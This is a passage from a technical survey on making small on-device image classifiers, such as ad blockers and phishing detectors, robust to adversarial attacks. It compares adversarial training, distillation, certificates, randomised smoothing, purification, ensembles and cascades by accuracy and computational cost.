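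Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count the cost of each round in forward passes, where one pass is a single run of the model on an image. They use a loss called TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the original and the altered image. The loop goes like this:

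1. Run the model on the original image (1 pass).
2. Take ten PGD steps. Each needs one run of the model and one gradient with respect to the image, which costs about as much as another run (20 passes).
3. Run the model on the original and the altered image and compute the loss (2 passes).
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, for both images, and update the weights (4 passes).

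This adds up to 27 passes. Ordinary training takes about three, so adversarial training costs about nine times as much per image.

### The best large models and the best small ones

Researchers usually measure a model's robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. The benchmark RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. These scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower them. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

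The table compares large and small networks on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255. The first row comes from *VanillaBench*, Bunzel's (2026) survey of 186 robust models, and the next two come from Bartoldson and colleagues. The small networks come from *CARD*, in which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested methods of training such networks. The operation counts are estimates.

| Network | Weights | Operations per image | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
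|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, adjusted after training | 365 million | 106 billion | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 365 million | 106 billion | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 23 billion | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| ResNet-18, best method | 11 million | 1.1 billion | 84.06% | 53.10% |
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 11 million | 1.1 billion | 82.50% | 48.04% |
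| MobileNetV2, best method | 2 million | 0.2 billion | 79.71% | 50.69% |
| MobileNetV2, plain adversarial training | 2 million | 0.2 billion | 79.99% | 45.11% |

The most robust network needs about 100 times as much computation as ResNet-18 and about 500 times as much as MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Percival uses, the largest network would need 49 times as many operations, or about 5 trillion, which is far too many for a browser that has to check dozens of pictures on a page.

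On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255. The best model in Bunzel's survey, which has about 200 million weights, labels 78.80 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 62.12 per cent under attack. The least accurate of the 30 ImageNet models, a ResNet-18, scores 52.92 per cent on unaltered images and about 25 per cent under attack.

Progress on the highest scores has slowed. The newest model in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024, and in May 2026 *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still described the network that scored 73.71 per cent as the state of the art. Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best network got wrong, and often could not name the original class either. The team estimated that people would score about 90 per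 cent on the whole test, because some of the changes make a horse, for example, look like something else.

### The cost to ordinary accuracy

Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar structure. The robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100.

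These figures allow a fuller version of the calculation by Raff and colleagues, who assumed that a robust model is equally accurate on attacked and unaltered inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, C the robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, R its accuracy under attack and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the two models make equally many errors when

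p = (A − C) / (A − C + R).

An ordinary ResNet-18 is 93.02 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. The best robust ResNet-18 in the table is a better choice only if attackers have altered more than 14 per cent of inputs. For the most robust large network, this threshold, p, is between 2 and 7 per cent, depending on which ordinary model it replaces. A phone-sized model therefore gets less protection from adversarial training and loses more accuracy on unaltered inputs.

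The formula counts all errors equally, but in a phishing detector even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary pages could cause many false warnings. Raising the threshold to stop them would make evasion easier again.

### Why robustness takes more weights and more data

An ordinary classifier has to put each training image on the right side of the boundary between two classes, while a robust one also has to do this for every image within ε of it. A simple boundary may separate the training images but cut through the regions around them, so a robust model needs a boundary with more bends, which takes more weights to describe. It also needs more data, because a model can learn to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones.

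Bartoldson and colleagues measured both effects by training eight networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, they estimated the loss as

L ≈ 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The last term is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

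The formula suggests that small size explains only part of the gap in the table. Going from 267 million weights to 11 million raises the first term from 0.063 to 0.137. By the researchers' conversion from loss to accuracy, this lowers accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points, but the best ResNet-18 trails the best large networks by more than 20. The training data probably account for much of the rest. Li and colleagues used the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images, whereas the network that reached 73.71 per cent was trained on 500 million, most of them synthetic. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) list a network of about the same size and type as ResNet-18 that reaches 58.50 per cent, and its training did include synthetic images.

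This is encouraging for on-device classifiers, because extra training data don't slow the finished model down. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a developer can halve the size of a well-chosen model with about 10 per cent more training computation. Their network with 79 million weights was about a percentage point more robust than an earlier one with 267 million. But the smaller the model, the more extra training each further reduction requires. By the formula, a network with 11 million weights would need about 350 times as many images to match one with 267 million. The estimate is also less certain for small networks, because the researchers' fit excluded most runs that combined a small network with a large dataset, although including them hardly changed the result.

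Model size seems to matter more than the amount of training data for resisting cruder attacks. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on attacks that did not use gradients, such as random noise, masks and changes of style. Ten times as much data reduced the success of these attacks by 3.2 per cent on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4 per cent.

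How large a model has to be also depends on the task. Chehade, Ragusa and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Traffic Classification under Resource Constraints*, built classifiers for network traffic with at most 65,000 weights. The one that took raw bytes as input was over 99 per cent accurate, and after adversarial training it was still more than 96 per cent accurate under attack. A version that took the same traffic as a series of packets was less than 35 per cent accurate under attack before adversarial training, which raised that figure by more than 60 points. The researchers attacked the models only with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, so stronger attacks might lower these figures. Still, a developer whose classes are this easy to tell apart may not face much of a trade-off. Ads and news-feed posts are harder to tell apart, and Percival often confused them even without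 an attack.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). An ordinary label only identifies a picture as a cat. A teacher might assign a probability of 70 per cent to cat and 20 per cent to dog, from which the student can learn how close the picture is to the boundary between cat and dog. In robust distillation, the developer alters each picture to mislead the student and trains the student to match the output of a robust teacher.

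In Li and colleagues' tests, learning from a much larger teacher model raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 from 48.04 to 53.10 per cent, about a point below the teacher's. MobileNetV2 rose from 45.11 to 50.69 per cent. Their contribution, which also lets the student correct the teacher, accounts for less than half a point of ResNet-18's gain. For MobileNetV2, an older method reached 50.49 per cent and was nearly three points more accurate on inputs that had not been attacked, so it would be the better choice for most products.

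A more robust teacher doesn't necessarily produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 with several teachers, using the same method each time. A teacher with a robust accuracy of 56.94 per cent produced a student with 52.21 per cent, but a teacher with 73.71 per cent produced one with only 44.07 per cent. The stronger teacher usually remained confident on pictures altered to fool the student, so its answers added little to the ordinary labels, and the student overfitted. Giving more weight to pictures on which the teacher was unsure raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.34 per cent, still below the 52.21 per cent achieved with the weaker teacher.

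Comparisons between such studies need care. Plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 gave 48.04 per cent in one and 40.85 per cent in the other. That difference is larger than the one distillation made in Li and colleagues' tests. The studies may have stopped training at different points, which could affect the results because robustness on new images often falls late in training.

### Pruning and quantisation

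Ordinary pruning can delete weights that a model needs to resist attack. The developer can instead keep the weights that most affect the loss under attack, then continue adversarial training. On RobustBench, a large network reaches 59.53 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and a pruned network of the same structure, from HYDRA (2020), reaches 57.14 per cent. Pruned models are not always faster, because phone chips gain little from scattered zeros. To gain speed, the developer generally has to remove whole units, which makes it harder to preserve accuracy.

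Researchers disagree about whether quantisation helps models resist attack. Meyers (2025) reports in the thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy. *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms* (2021) found that quantised models resisted attacks better in every case, with median improvements of 2.4 to 23.8 per cent depending on the attack.

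The second result is weak evidence of robustness. The researchers prepared their attacks on full-precision models on a computer and then showed the altered pictures to the quantised models on a phone, so they measured how well the attacks transferred. One of the attacks stops just past the boundary between two classes, and rounding the weights can shift that boundary enough to undo the attack. An attacker who has the phone's model would aim at the shifted boundary.

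Quantisation also hides gradients. A rounded number stays constant over small changes in its input and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this with a copy of the model that rounds on the forward pass but ignores the rounding when computing gradients. Rounding does not remove the perturbation from the image either, because image files already store each colour value as one of 256 levels, and a change of 8/255 is exactly eight levels. A study would have to attack the quantised model using gradients that ignore the rounding to show that low precision helps.

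### Certificates in one or two passes

For some models, robustness certificates take little computation. They are useful for on-device software because they hold no matter how much an attacker knows about the model.

Interval bounds track the whole range of permitted inputs through the network. Suppose a layer's inputs have midpoints c and may each differ from them by up to r. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, the outputs have midpoints Wc + b and may differ from them by up to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Most networks then replace negative numbers with zero, and the method does the same to both ends of each range. If the lower bound on the final score is above the threshold, no permitted change can make the classifier miss the input. The calculation takes about as much computation as two passes through the network.

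The ranges are often too wide. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, each of which an attacker may change by 0.1:

- The first layer computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
- The score is the first of these minus the second. Interval bounds put it between 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0.
- The score is really just 2x₂, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

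With a threshold of 0.3, no attack can succeed, but the method fails to prove this because it treats the two results as independent, even though both depend on the same inputs. The resulting error grows from layer to layer. Certified training therefore adds the width of the ranges to the loss. This pushes the network towards weights that keep the ranges narrow, which also limits what it can learn.

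Lipschitz-limited networks limit how much the score can change when the input changes. If the layers stretch the distance between two inputs by factors of at most K₁, K₂ and so on, the whole network stretches it by at most K = K₁ × K₂ × …. A change δ to the input then moves the score by at most K‖δ‖₂. With K = 1, a score that is 0.2 above the threshold stays above it for every change with an l2 norm below 0.2. Computing this guarantee takes one ordinary forward pass and a subtraction.

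By 2024, interval methods could certify about 35 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images at an l∞ budget of 8/255, with an accuracy on unaltered images of little more than 50 per cent. At 2/255 they certified just over 60 per cent. Lipschitz-limited networks certified between 70 and 80 per cent under an l2 budget of 36/255, which is so small that, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, it changes each by less than one level. More recent work, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), combines certified training with a teacher model.

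Few developers would accept a classifier that gets nearly half of ordinary inputs wrong. Certificates for small perturbations reduce accuracy less, but they would not have covered most of the attacks on ad blockers and phishing detectors. Randomised smoothing gives certificates for larger networks, but it needs many passes through the network for each answer.

### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Lee and Chung took a student model with a robust accuracy of 50.35 per cent and tested it on six kinds of attack not used in its training, some with larger budgets and some not limited by a norm. Its accuracy fell to 27.19 per cent. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tried nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. Accuracy was lower than random guessing when only the worst result for each model counted.

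A developer can train a model against several kinds of change at once by generating one attack of each kind and training on the most damaging one. With three kinds, each training round takes about 70 passes instead of 27. The finished model is no slower, but resisting one kind of change can conflict with resisting another.

A model that resists one kind of attack can be vulnerable to another. Suppose that images of class A have a value of 0.75 in one pixel and 0.51 in a thousand others, and that images of class B have 0.25 in the first pixel and 0.49 in the rest. One attacker may change every pixel by up to 8/255, about 0.031, and another may change a single pixel by any amount. The first attacker can turn a class A image into one with 0.72 in the first pixel and 0.49 in the others. The second can produce the same image from class B, so no classifier can label it correctly in both cases.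 A model can resist the first attacker by relying on the first pixel, or the second attacker by relying on the other thousand.

Real classes differ in more ways than this, and people cope with both kinds of change in photographs, so the conflict may be avoidable there. But a small model has less capacity to learn several independent signs of the same class. The developer would also have to anticipate changes that fit no mathematical norm, such as a phisher recolouring or removing a logo.

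### Meaningless inputs that trigger the classifier

Adversarial training covers images close to the training images. It does little to control how the model classifies other images, and a publisher can look for decoys among them.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random noise by gradient steps until a network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90 per cent confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated in how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, they varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about ten by the same measure. A small change to almost any picture is therefore enough to make the ordinary network classify it as a cat.

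Robust networks were much more selective, with about 250 directions for the best of them, but they still accepted an enormous number of meaningless pictures with high confidence. Nearly all the pictures still looked like noise, except for some samples from a few classes in the most robust networks, which resembled a horse, a dog or a deer.

Robust training makes the attacker's search for a decoy harder. Starting from noise, the attacker has to change the picture about as much as swapping it for another random one would. A change that large would stop someone who had to keep the original recognisable, but a decoy has no original to preserve. The publisher only has to keep it from spoiling the page. A developer could add noise and decoys to the training data as a separate class, but this covers only the kinds of decoy the developer thinks of.

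### Whether retraining costs more than attacking

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2019 that retraining always takes far more resources than making new attacks. They are right about computation. Training a ResNet-18 adversarially on 50,000 images for 200 rounds takes about 270 million passes, while a 100-step PGD attack takes about 200, so retraining once takes as much computation as about 1.35 million attacks. Meyers found that the time to generate adversarial examples often grows only in proportion to their number, which he also counts as an advantage for the attacker.

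The developer can handle the extra computation, so the comparison matters less than it seems. Adversarial training would increase the time needed to retrain Percival's network from nine minutes to about 80. Even the network with 365 million weights would take only about 40 days to train on a single modern AI chip, or ten days on four, at the speed Bartoldson and colleagues assume.

Retraining is a burden if it has to happen on the user's device, for instance to adapt the model to that user's data. Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024) found in *RobustDA* that adversarial retraining on a small computer took 17 to 135 times as long as ordinary adaptation. Their method was about four times as fast as the alternatives. Ad blockers and phishing detectors don't need on-device retraining, since the developer can send every user the same model.

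The difficulty of the next attack after the developer retrains matters more. The best small network in the table still mislabels 47 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images under a change of at most 8/255. Against an equally robust detector, a phisher who could try different designs would need about two on average to get one past it. An ad network that has to show a particular ad would get about half of its ads through with changes this small, and would have to alter the others more visibly.

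## Defences that compute more at the moment of decision

Unlike adversarial training, some defences do extra computation on every input. The software may classify many noisy copies of the input, try to clean it first, or run a second model on it. Each of these methods takes time on the user's hardware.

The forward pass, one run of the classifier on one input, is a useful unit for measuring how much computation these defences need. If a pass takes 5 milliseconds and the software has 100 milliseconds to answer, it has time for 20 passes. That speed is realistic for a small model. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed two small networks on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. Their figures work out at about 2.4 and 6.9 milliseconds per pass on 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

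### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives almost any classifier a certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that most later work uses:

1. Make n copies of the input and add fresh random noise to every value of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and return the most common label.
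3. From the votes, compute a lower bound p on the probability that the classifier gives this label to a noisy copy.
4. If p is above 0.5, no change with an l2 norm below R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority label.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

The formula comes from the case where the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at a distance d from the input. A noisy copy changes class only if the noise pushes it further than d towards the boundary, so it keeps its label with probability p = Φ(d/σ), which gives d = σΦ⁻¹(p). Real boundaries are curved, but Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat one is the worst case for any given p, so the radius holds for every classifier.

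The lower bound on p depends on the number of votes, n. If all n votes agree and the developer accepts an error rate of 0.001, then p ≥ 0.001^(1/n), because a label with a lower probability would win all n votes less than once in a thousand tries. The table gives the results for σ = 0.25 at 5 milliseconds per pass.

| Passes, all agreeing | Time | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
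| 10 | 0.05 s | 0.501 | less than 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.1 s | 0.708 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.5 s | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 5 s | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 50 s | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 500 s | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Nine or fewer passes cannot certify any radius. At 20 passes, one vote for a different class lowers p to about 0.62 and the radius to 0.08. Increasing the number of passes 5,000-fold, from 20 to 100,000, makes the radius only seven times as large.

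Even the largest radius in the table is small for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Percival uses. Changing all 150,528 colour values in such a picture by one level out of 255 gives an l2 norm of 1.5. The attack on Percival could change each value by up to two levels, which gives a norm of up to 3.0.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier labelled 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 1.0. At σ = 1.0, they could certify a correct label at radius 3.0 for 12 per cent of the images. The original classifier also has to be trained on noisy images. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, smoothing certified 63.4 per cent of images at some radius with such training and 8.4 per cent without it.

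### Predicting without certifying

A device can use the majority vote without computing a certificate. The developer can run the 100,000 passes on test images in a data centre to measure what share of inputs the classifier protects. The device then needs only enough passes to identify the winning label. On a graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture but 0.15 seconds to label one with 100 passes.

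The procedure abstains when the vote is too close. If only two labels receive votes, an error rate of 0.001 requires at least 18 of 20 votes to agree, or 67 of 100. On unaltered ImageNet images, it abstained 12 per cent of the time with 100 votes, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit the classifier's ability to abstain. Suppose 95 per cent of noisy copies of an ad get the label "ad". A 20-vote classifier then abstains about 8 per cent of the time. If the attacker lowers the share to 80 per cent, the majority label is still right, but the classifier abstains 79 per cent of the time. With a flat boundary and σ = 0.25, this takes a change with an l2 norm of only 0.2.

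Computing a certificate on the device would add limited protection. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of label, but does not show that the current label is correct or that the input is unaltered. An ad blocker never receives the original ad, so if the ad network has moved the picture far enough past the decision boundary, the software can certify it as "not an ad". Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can guide an attacker's search. They recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model, but an attacker with a copy of the app can compute them directly.

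### Cheaper certificates

Some recent methods reduce the number of passes by stopping as soon as the vote is clear enough, but *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that two such methods still averaged 5,883 and 7,281 passes on CIFAR-10, instead of 10,000. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses tighter statistics to get better certificates from the same votes. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes the computation needed for sampling as prohibitive and returns to certificates that take one pass, like those of the Lipschitz-limited networks discussed earlier.

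Park and colleagues' own method also needs only one pass. They train a second network to predict, from the unaltered input, what share of the noisy copies would get each label. They then subtract a safety margin, set by comparing predictions with real votes on held-out images. On CIFAR-10 this certified a correct label for 70.26 per cent of test images, compared with 70.88 per cent for 10,000 real votes. The method saves as much computation as its preparation uses after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, which is very few for an app with millions of users.

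The method's guarantee is weaker than a certificate from ordinary smoothing, which holds whatever the attacker knows. In the main comparison, the bound may be wrong for up to a quarter of inputs, although the researchers also tested stricter settings. More seriously, the margin is valid only for inputs that resemble the held-out pictures. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recalibrating when the inputs change. But an attacker chooses the inputs, and can search for pictures on which the second network overestimates the vote.

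Lin and colleagues replace the votes with a formula. They assume the network is roughly linear near the input, calculate how noise would spread its outputs, and draw samples from the resulting distribution, which takes much less computation than running the network. On the Raspberry Pi, this cut the time per certificate from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds for one network and from 240.2 to 0.9 seconds for another.

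The reported results give a reason to doubt these certificates, despite the impressive times. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the formula certified a correct label for 85.4 per cent of images, while 100,000 real votes did so for only 8.4 per cent. The votes directly measure how the network labels noisy pictures. If it gets most of them wrong, the formula must be certifying an idealised version of the network, and the theorem does not apply to the real one.

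### Random changes to the input

Another defence is to resize, crop or compress each input, or add noise to it, and classify the result once. This takes much less computation, about one pass through the classifier. Developers hope an attack prepared for one exact set of pixels will fail on slightly different ones.

Such defences often look strong in tests because they give the attacker misleading gradients. The gradient changes from one random crop to the next, so each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) partly undoes the last. Compression, like quantisation, hides gradients by rounding. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described these effects in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and showed how to get around them.

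The attacker counters random changes by averaging the gradient over many draws, as in the method for making attacks survive unknown alterations. If the random part of each gradient is independent, averaging 20 draws reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. If the defence uses compression, the attacker ignores the compression when computing the gradient, as with the rounding in a quantised model.

An attacker who takes 200 steps with 20 draws each must compute 4,000 gradients, which takes about 8,000 passes. At 5 milliseconds per pass, the attacker needs 40 seconds to prepare a picture against a defence that runs in one pass on the device.

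### Purification

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before classification. The leading methods use diffusion models, networks that generate pictures by removing noise step by step. They add enough noise to the input picture to mask the perturbation, use the diffusion model to remove the noise, and pass the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier.

Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *LightPure*, timed purifiers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. The purifiers added between four and more than 50 times the classifier's own running time. Their own design, which cleans the picture in a single step, was the fastest at about 200 milliseconds. It takes up 174 MB, compared with 3.3 MB for the classifier. Its running time would equal 40 passes of a classifier that answers in 5 milliseconds. The test pictures were also tiny, and a page can contain dozens of larger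 ones.

The first robustness results for purifiers were better than those of most robust networks. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, was originally reported to have 70.64 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Purifiers are hard to attack because computing the gradient through every denoising step can take more memory than a graphics card has, so early evaluations used approximate gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient directly where memory allowed and otherwise approximated the purifier with fewer, larger denoising steps. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the older gradients and with theirs. The last two defences in the table do not use diffusion.

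| Defence | Older gradients | Better gradients |
|---|---|---|
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| SODEF | 57.76% | 49.28% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0% |

The classifier inside SODEF scored 53.69 per cent under attack on its own, so SODEF's extra computation made it less robust. AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of the diffusion purifiers, leaving DiffPure at 63.60 per cent, because it handles randomness less well than PGD with averaged gradients. Lee and Kim advise computing gradients through the whole defence, which largely follows earlier recommendations by Croce and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*.

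Part of the remaining robustness comes from randomness too. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that the purifier's random noise affected its output about 170 times as much as small differences between input pictures did. The purifier also does not restore the original picture. Its output was further from the original than the attacked picture was, with the average l2 distance rising from 1.08 to 3.64 in one test. But when they kept the noise fixed, the purifier drew similar pictures closer together, reducing a spread of about 1.0 to 0.24. This shrinks perturbations and accounts for the genuine part of the protection.

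Liu and Wei cite an evaluation in which DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 16.8 per cent once the attacker knew the random noise. A real attacker would not know what noise a victim's device will use, so the 46.84 per cent figure is a better estimate of robustness for a single viewing. But an advertiser whose ad appears thousands of times faces new random noise each time, and profits whenever the defence fails to protect the user.

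Purification makes attacks take more computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a purifier with nine denoising steps, starting from 64 correctly classified pictures, and estimates the purifier's worst-case accuracy at 14.1 per cent. The attack took two data-centre chips two days, or about an hour and a half of chip time per picture. That would be too slow for an attacker working live, but an ad network or phisher could spend that long on a picture that many people will see.

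Giving different users different purifiers may not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on one diffusion purifier and tested them on eight other defences, including simple filters and JPEG compression. At a budget of only 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average. The same classifier was used with every purifier, and the attacker had full access to it, as is likely on a phone.

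Khalili and colleagues report robust accuracy above 80 per cent on average when the attacker doesn't have the exact purifier and classifier. They consider this the most realistic case, because full knowledge would require physical access to the device. That is reasonable for a robot the attacker doesn't own, but a phisher who installs a browser has a copy of any purifier and classifier it contains.

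### Several models at once

An ensemble runs several models and combines their votes, so k models of equal size require k passes and k times the storage of one. Khalili and colleagues compared their purifier with a moving target defence, which combines the votes of 10 to 20 small models and retrains them from time to time. With ten models, the moving target defence needed about 35 MB for CIFAR-10, far less than the purifier, but took more than twice as long as the purifier to classify an input.

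Voting helps less than it would if the models failed independently, because models trained for the same task share weaknesses. If 11 models did fail independently, an attack prepared elsewhere that fooled each of them 35 per cent of the time would fool a majority only 15 per cent of the time. An attacker who has all 11 can also add up their losses and run PGD against the sum. Each step takes 11 times as much computation, but this matters little if the attacker can run it overnight. According to Khalili and colleagues, the threat model for the moving target defence left out such attackers.

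The software could instead pick one model at random for each input. This requires only one pass, but the device must still store all the models. The attacker then needs a change that fools most of the models, but doesn't need to know which one will run. Wang and colleagues warn that random switching fails for this reason when the defences are sensitive to the same changes.

### Rejecting suspicious inputs

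A detector checks whether somebody has tampered with an input, so that the software can reject inputs that fail the check. Running a separate detector of the same size as the classifier requires one extra pass. Another kind of detector compares the classifier's answers on the original input and a filtered copy, which also adds about one pass.

As Wang and colleagues note, such a detector behaves like an ordinary two-class classifier, so it has the same weakness. An attacker who has both models can minimise a combined loss, L = L₁ + cL₂, where L₁ measures how far the classifier's output is from the label the attacker wants, L₂ measures how strongly the detector flags the input, and c balances the two. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

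Even with a perfect detector, an ad blocker would have to either show or hide each rejected picture, and either rule would be easier for one of the attackers to exploit than the classifier was. If the blocker showed rejected pictures, an ad network would only have to make its ads look tampered with, and if it hid them, a publisher could use any visibly tampered picture as a decoy.

The ad blocker could compare the harm from its two possible errors. If showing an ad does harm S, hiding harmless content does harm H, and a share q of rejected pictures are ads, it should hide rejected pictures when qS > (1 − q)H. But the attackers largely determine q. Once the software hides rejected pictures, publishers can add harmless decoys that it will also reject, lowering q until hiding is the wrong choice.

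Asking the user, as Edge does about suspected scareware, avoids this problem if the questions are rare. If an ad blocker abstained on 12 per cent of pictures, as Cohen and colleagues' 100-vote classifier did on ImageNet, it would ask the user about six pictures on a page of 50.

A theoretical result links robust detection to robust classification when computing time is unlimited, so the latency budget matters here as well.

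### Passing hard cases to a slower model

A cascade spends extra time only on inputs that seem to need it. A fast model processes every input, decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a slower model on the device or on a server. If the fast model takes time c₁, the slow one takes c₂, and a share r of inputs is passed on, the average time is c₁ + rc₂. With c₁ = 5 milliseconds, c₂ = 500 milliseconds and r = 2 per cent, the average is 15 milliseconds, three times the fast model's time, but each input passed on still takes 505 milliseconds.

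The average does not show a weakness that Chrome's reports and Apple's second hash share. The second stage does not check inputs that the first has cleared, so it helps against false triggers but not against evasion.

The developer can make the first model send more cases to the slow model. The linear classifier from the earlier example gives a malicious page a score of 0.95. To bring the score below 0.5, the attacker must change each input value by about 1.7/255. If the first model clears only pages that score below 0.2, the attacker needs a change of about 2.8/255. This larger change is still hard to see, and many more harmless pages go to the slow model.

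Random checks would be harder to evade. Suppose a browser also sent the second stage a random one in every 1,000 pages that the first model had cleared. A phishing page with 10,000 views would almost certainly reach the second stage at least once, on average after about 1,000 views. If the second stage flagged it, a blocklist could protect later visitors. The first victims would get no protection, though, and the attacker might limit views per page.

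A second stage on a server can be much larger and is harder to attack, but using one loses the speed, offline use and privacy of a local model. The server receives part of the user's page, picture or call. If the software sends only doubtful cases, they include innocent content that looked suspicious, which may be more sensitive than average. For a nudity filter on a child's phone, uploading the doubtful pictures would defeat the purpose.

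### Attacks on the time limit

An ordinary image classifier does the same arithmetic for every picture, so a single picture cannot slow it down much. To cause delays, an attacker can send more inputs or design each one to trigger a slower part of the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues write that an attacker willing to disrupt the visit could make an ad blocker unpleasant to use, and that one way is to slow it down. A publisher could fill a page with pictures too faint to notice. At 11 milliseconds per picture, Percival would need 11 seconds to classify 1,000 of them on one processor core. The text reader, at 100 milliseconds each, would need 100 seconds. A model that classifies one screenshot of the page would be unaffected.

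Extra computation makes this attack stronger. With 20 votes per picture, Percival would take 220 seconds instead of 11. The software can process pictures in parallel and cache its answers for identical ones, but the publisher can defeat the cache by making each picture slightly different. The publisher's main constraint is that visitors without an ad blocker have to download the pictures too.

An attacker can also slow down defences that save time on easy inputs by making every input look doubtful. In the cascade above, this raises the average time from 15 to 505 milliseconds, about 34 times as much. If the slow stage runs on a phone, the attack also drains the battery, and if it runs on a server, the provider pays for the extra computing. Smoothing methods that stop early are less vulnerable. Park and colleagues' two examples averaged 5,883 and 7,281 passes with a limit of 10,000, so an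 attacker who forces close votes can increase the work by at most about 70%.

Huang and colleagues call such attacks on phones largely underexplored. One example they discuss is sponge poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that make more of the network's units active. Some chips save time and energy by skipping units whose output is zero, and a poisoned model has fewer of these. In tests on mobile processors, energy use and delay rose while accuracy stayed the same. The attack doesn't affect chips that don't skip zeros this way, and it requires access to the training data, which a publisher or phisher seldom has. Huang and colleagues also describe an attack that slows an app by inserting code into the step that prepares its inputs, but the victim would have to install the altered app.

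### When time runs out

A developer has to decide in advance what the software does if the classifier doesn't finish in time. The software can let the input through, which helps an attacker who wants to evade detection. Chrome's rule-based filter did this after half a second, and an attacker could exploit it with a slow page. The software can instead block the input until the classifier finishes, but then anyone who can slow the classifier can hide harmless content. An ad blocker faces the same choice when a picture is rejected.

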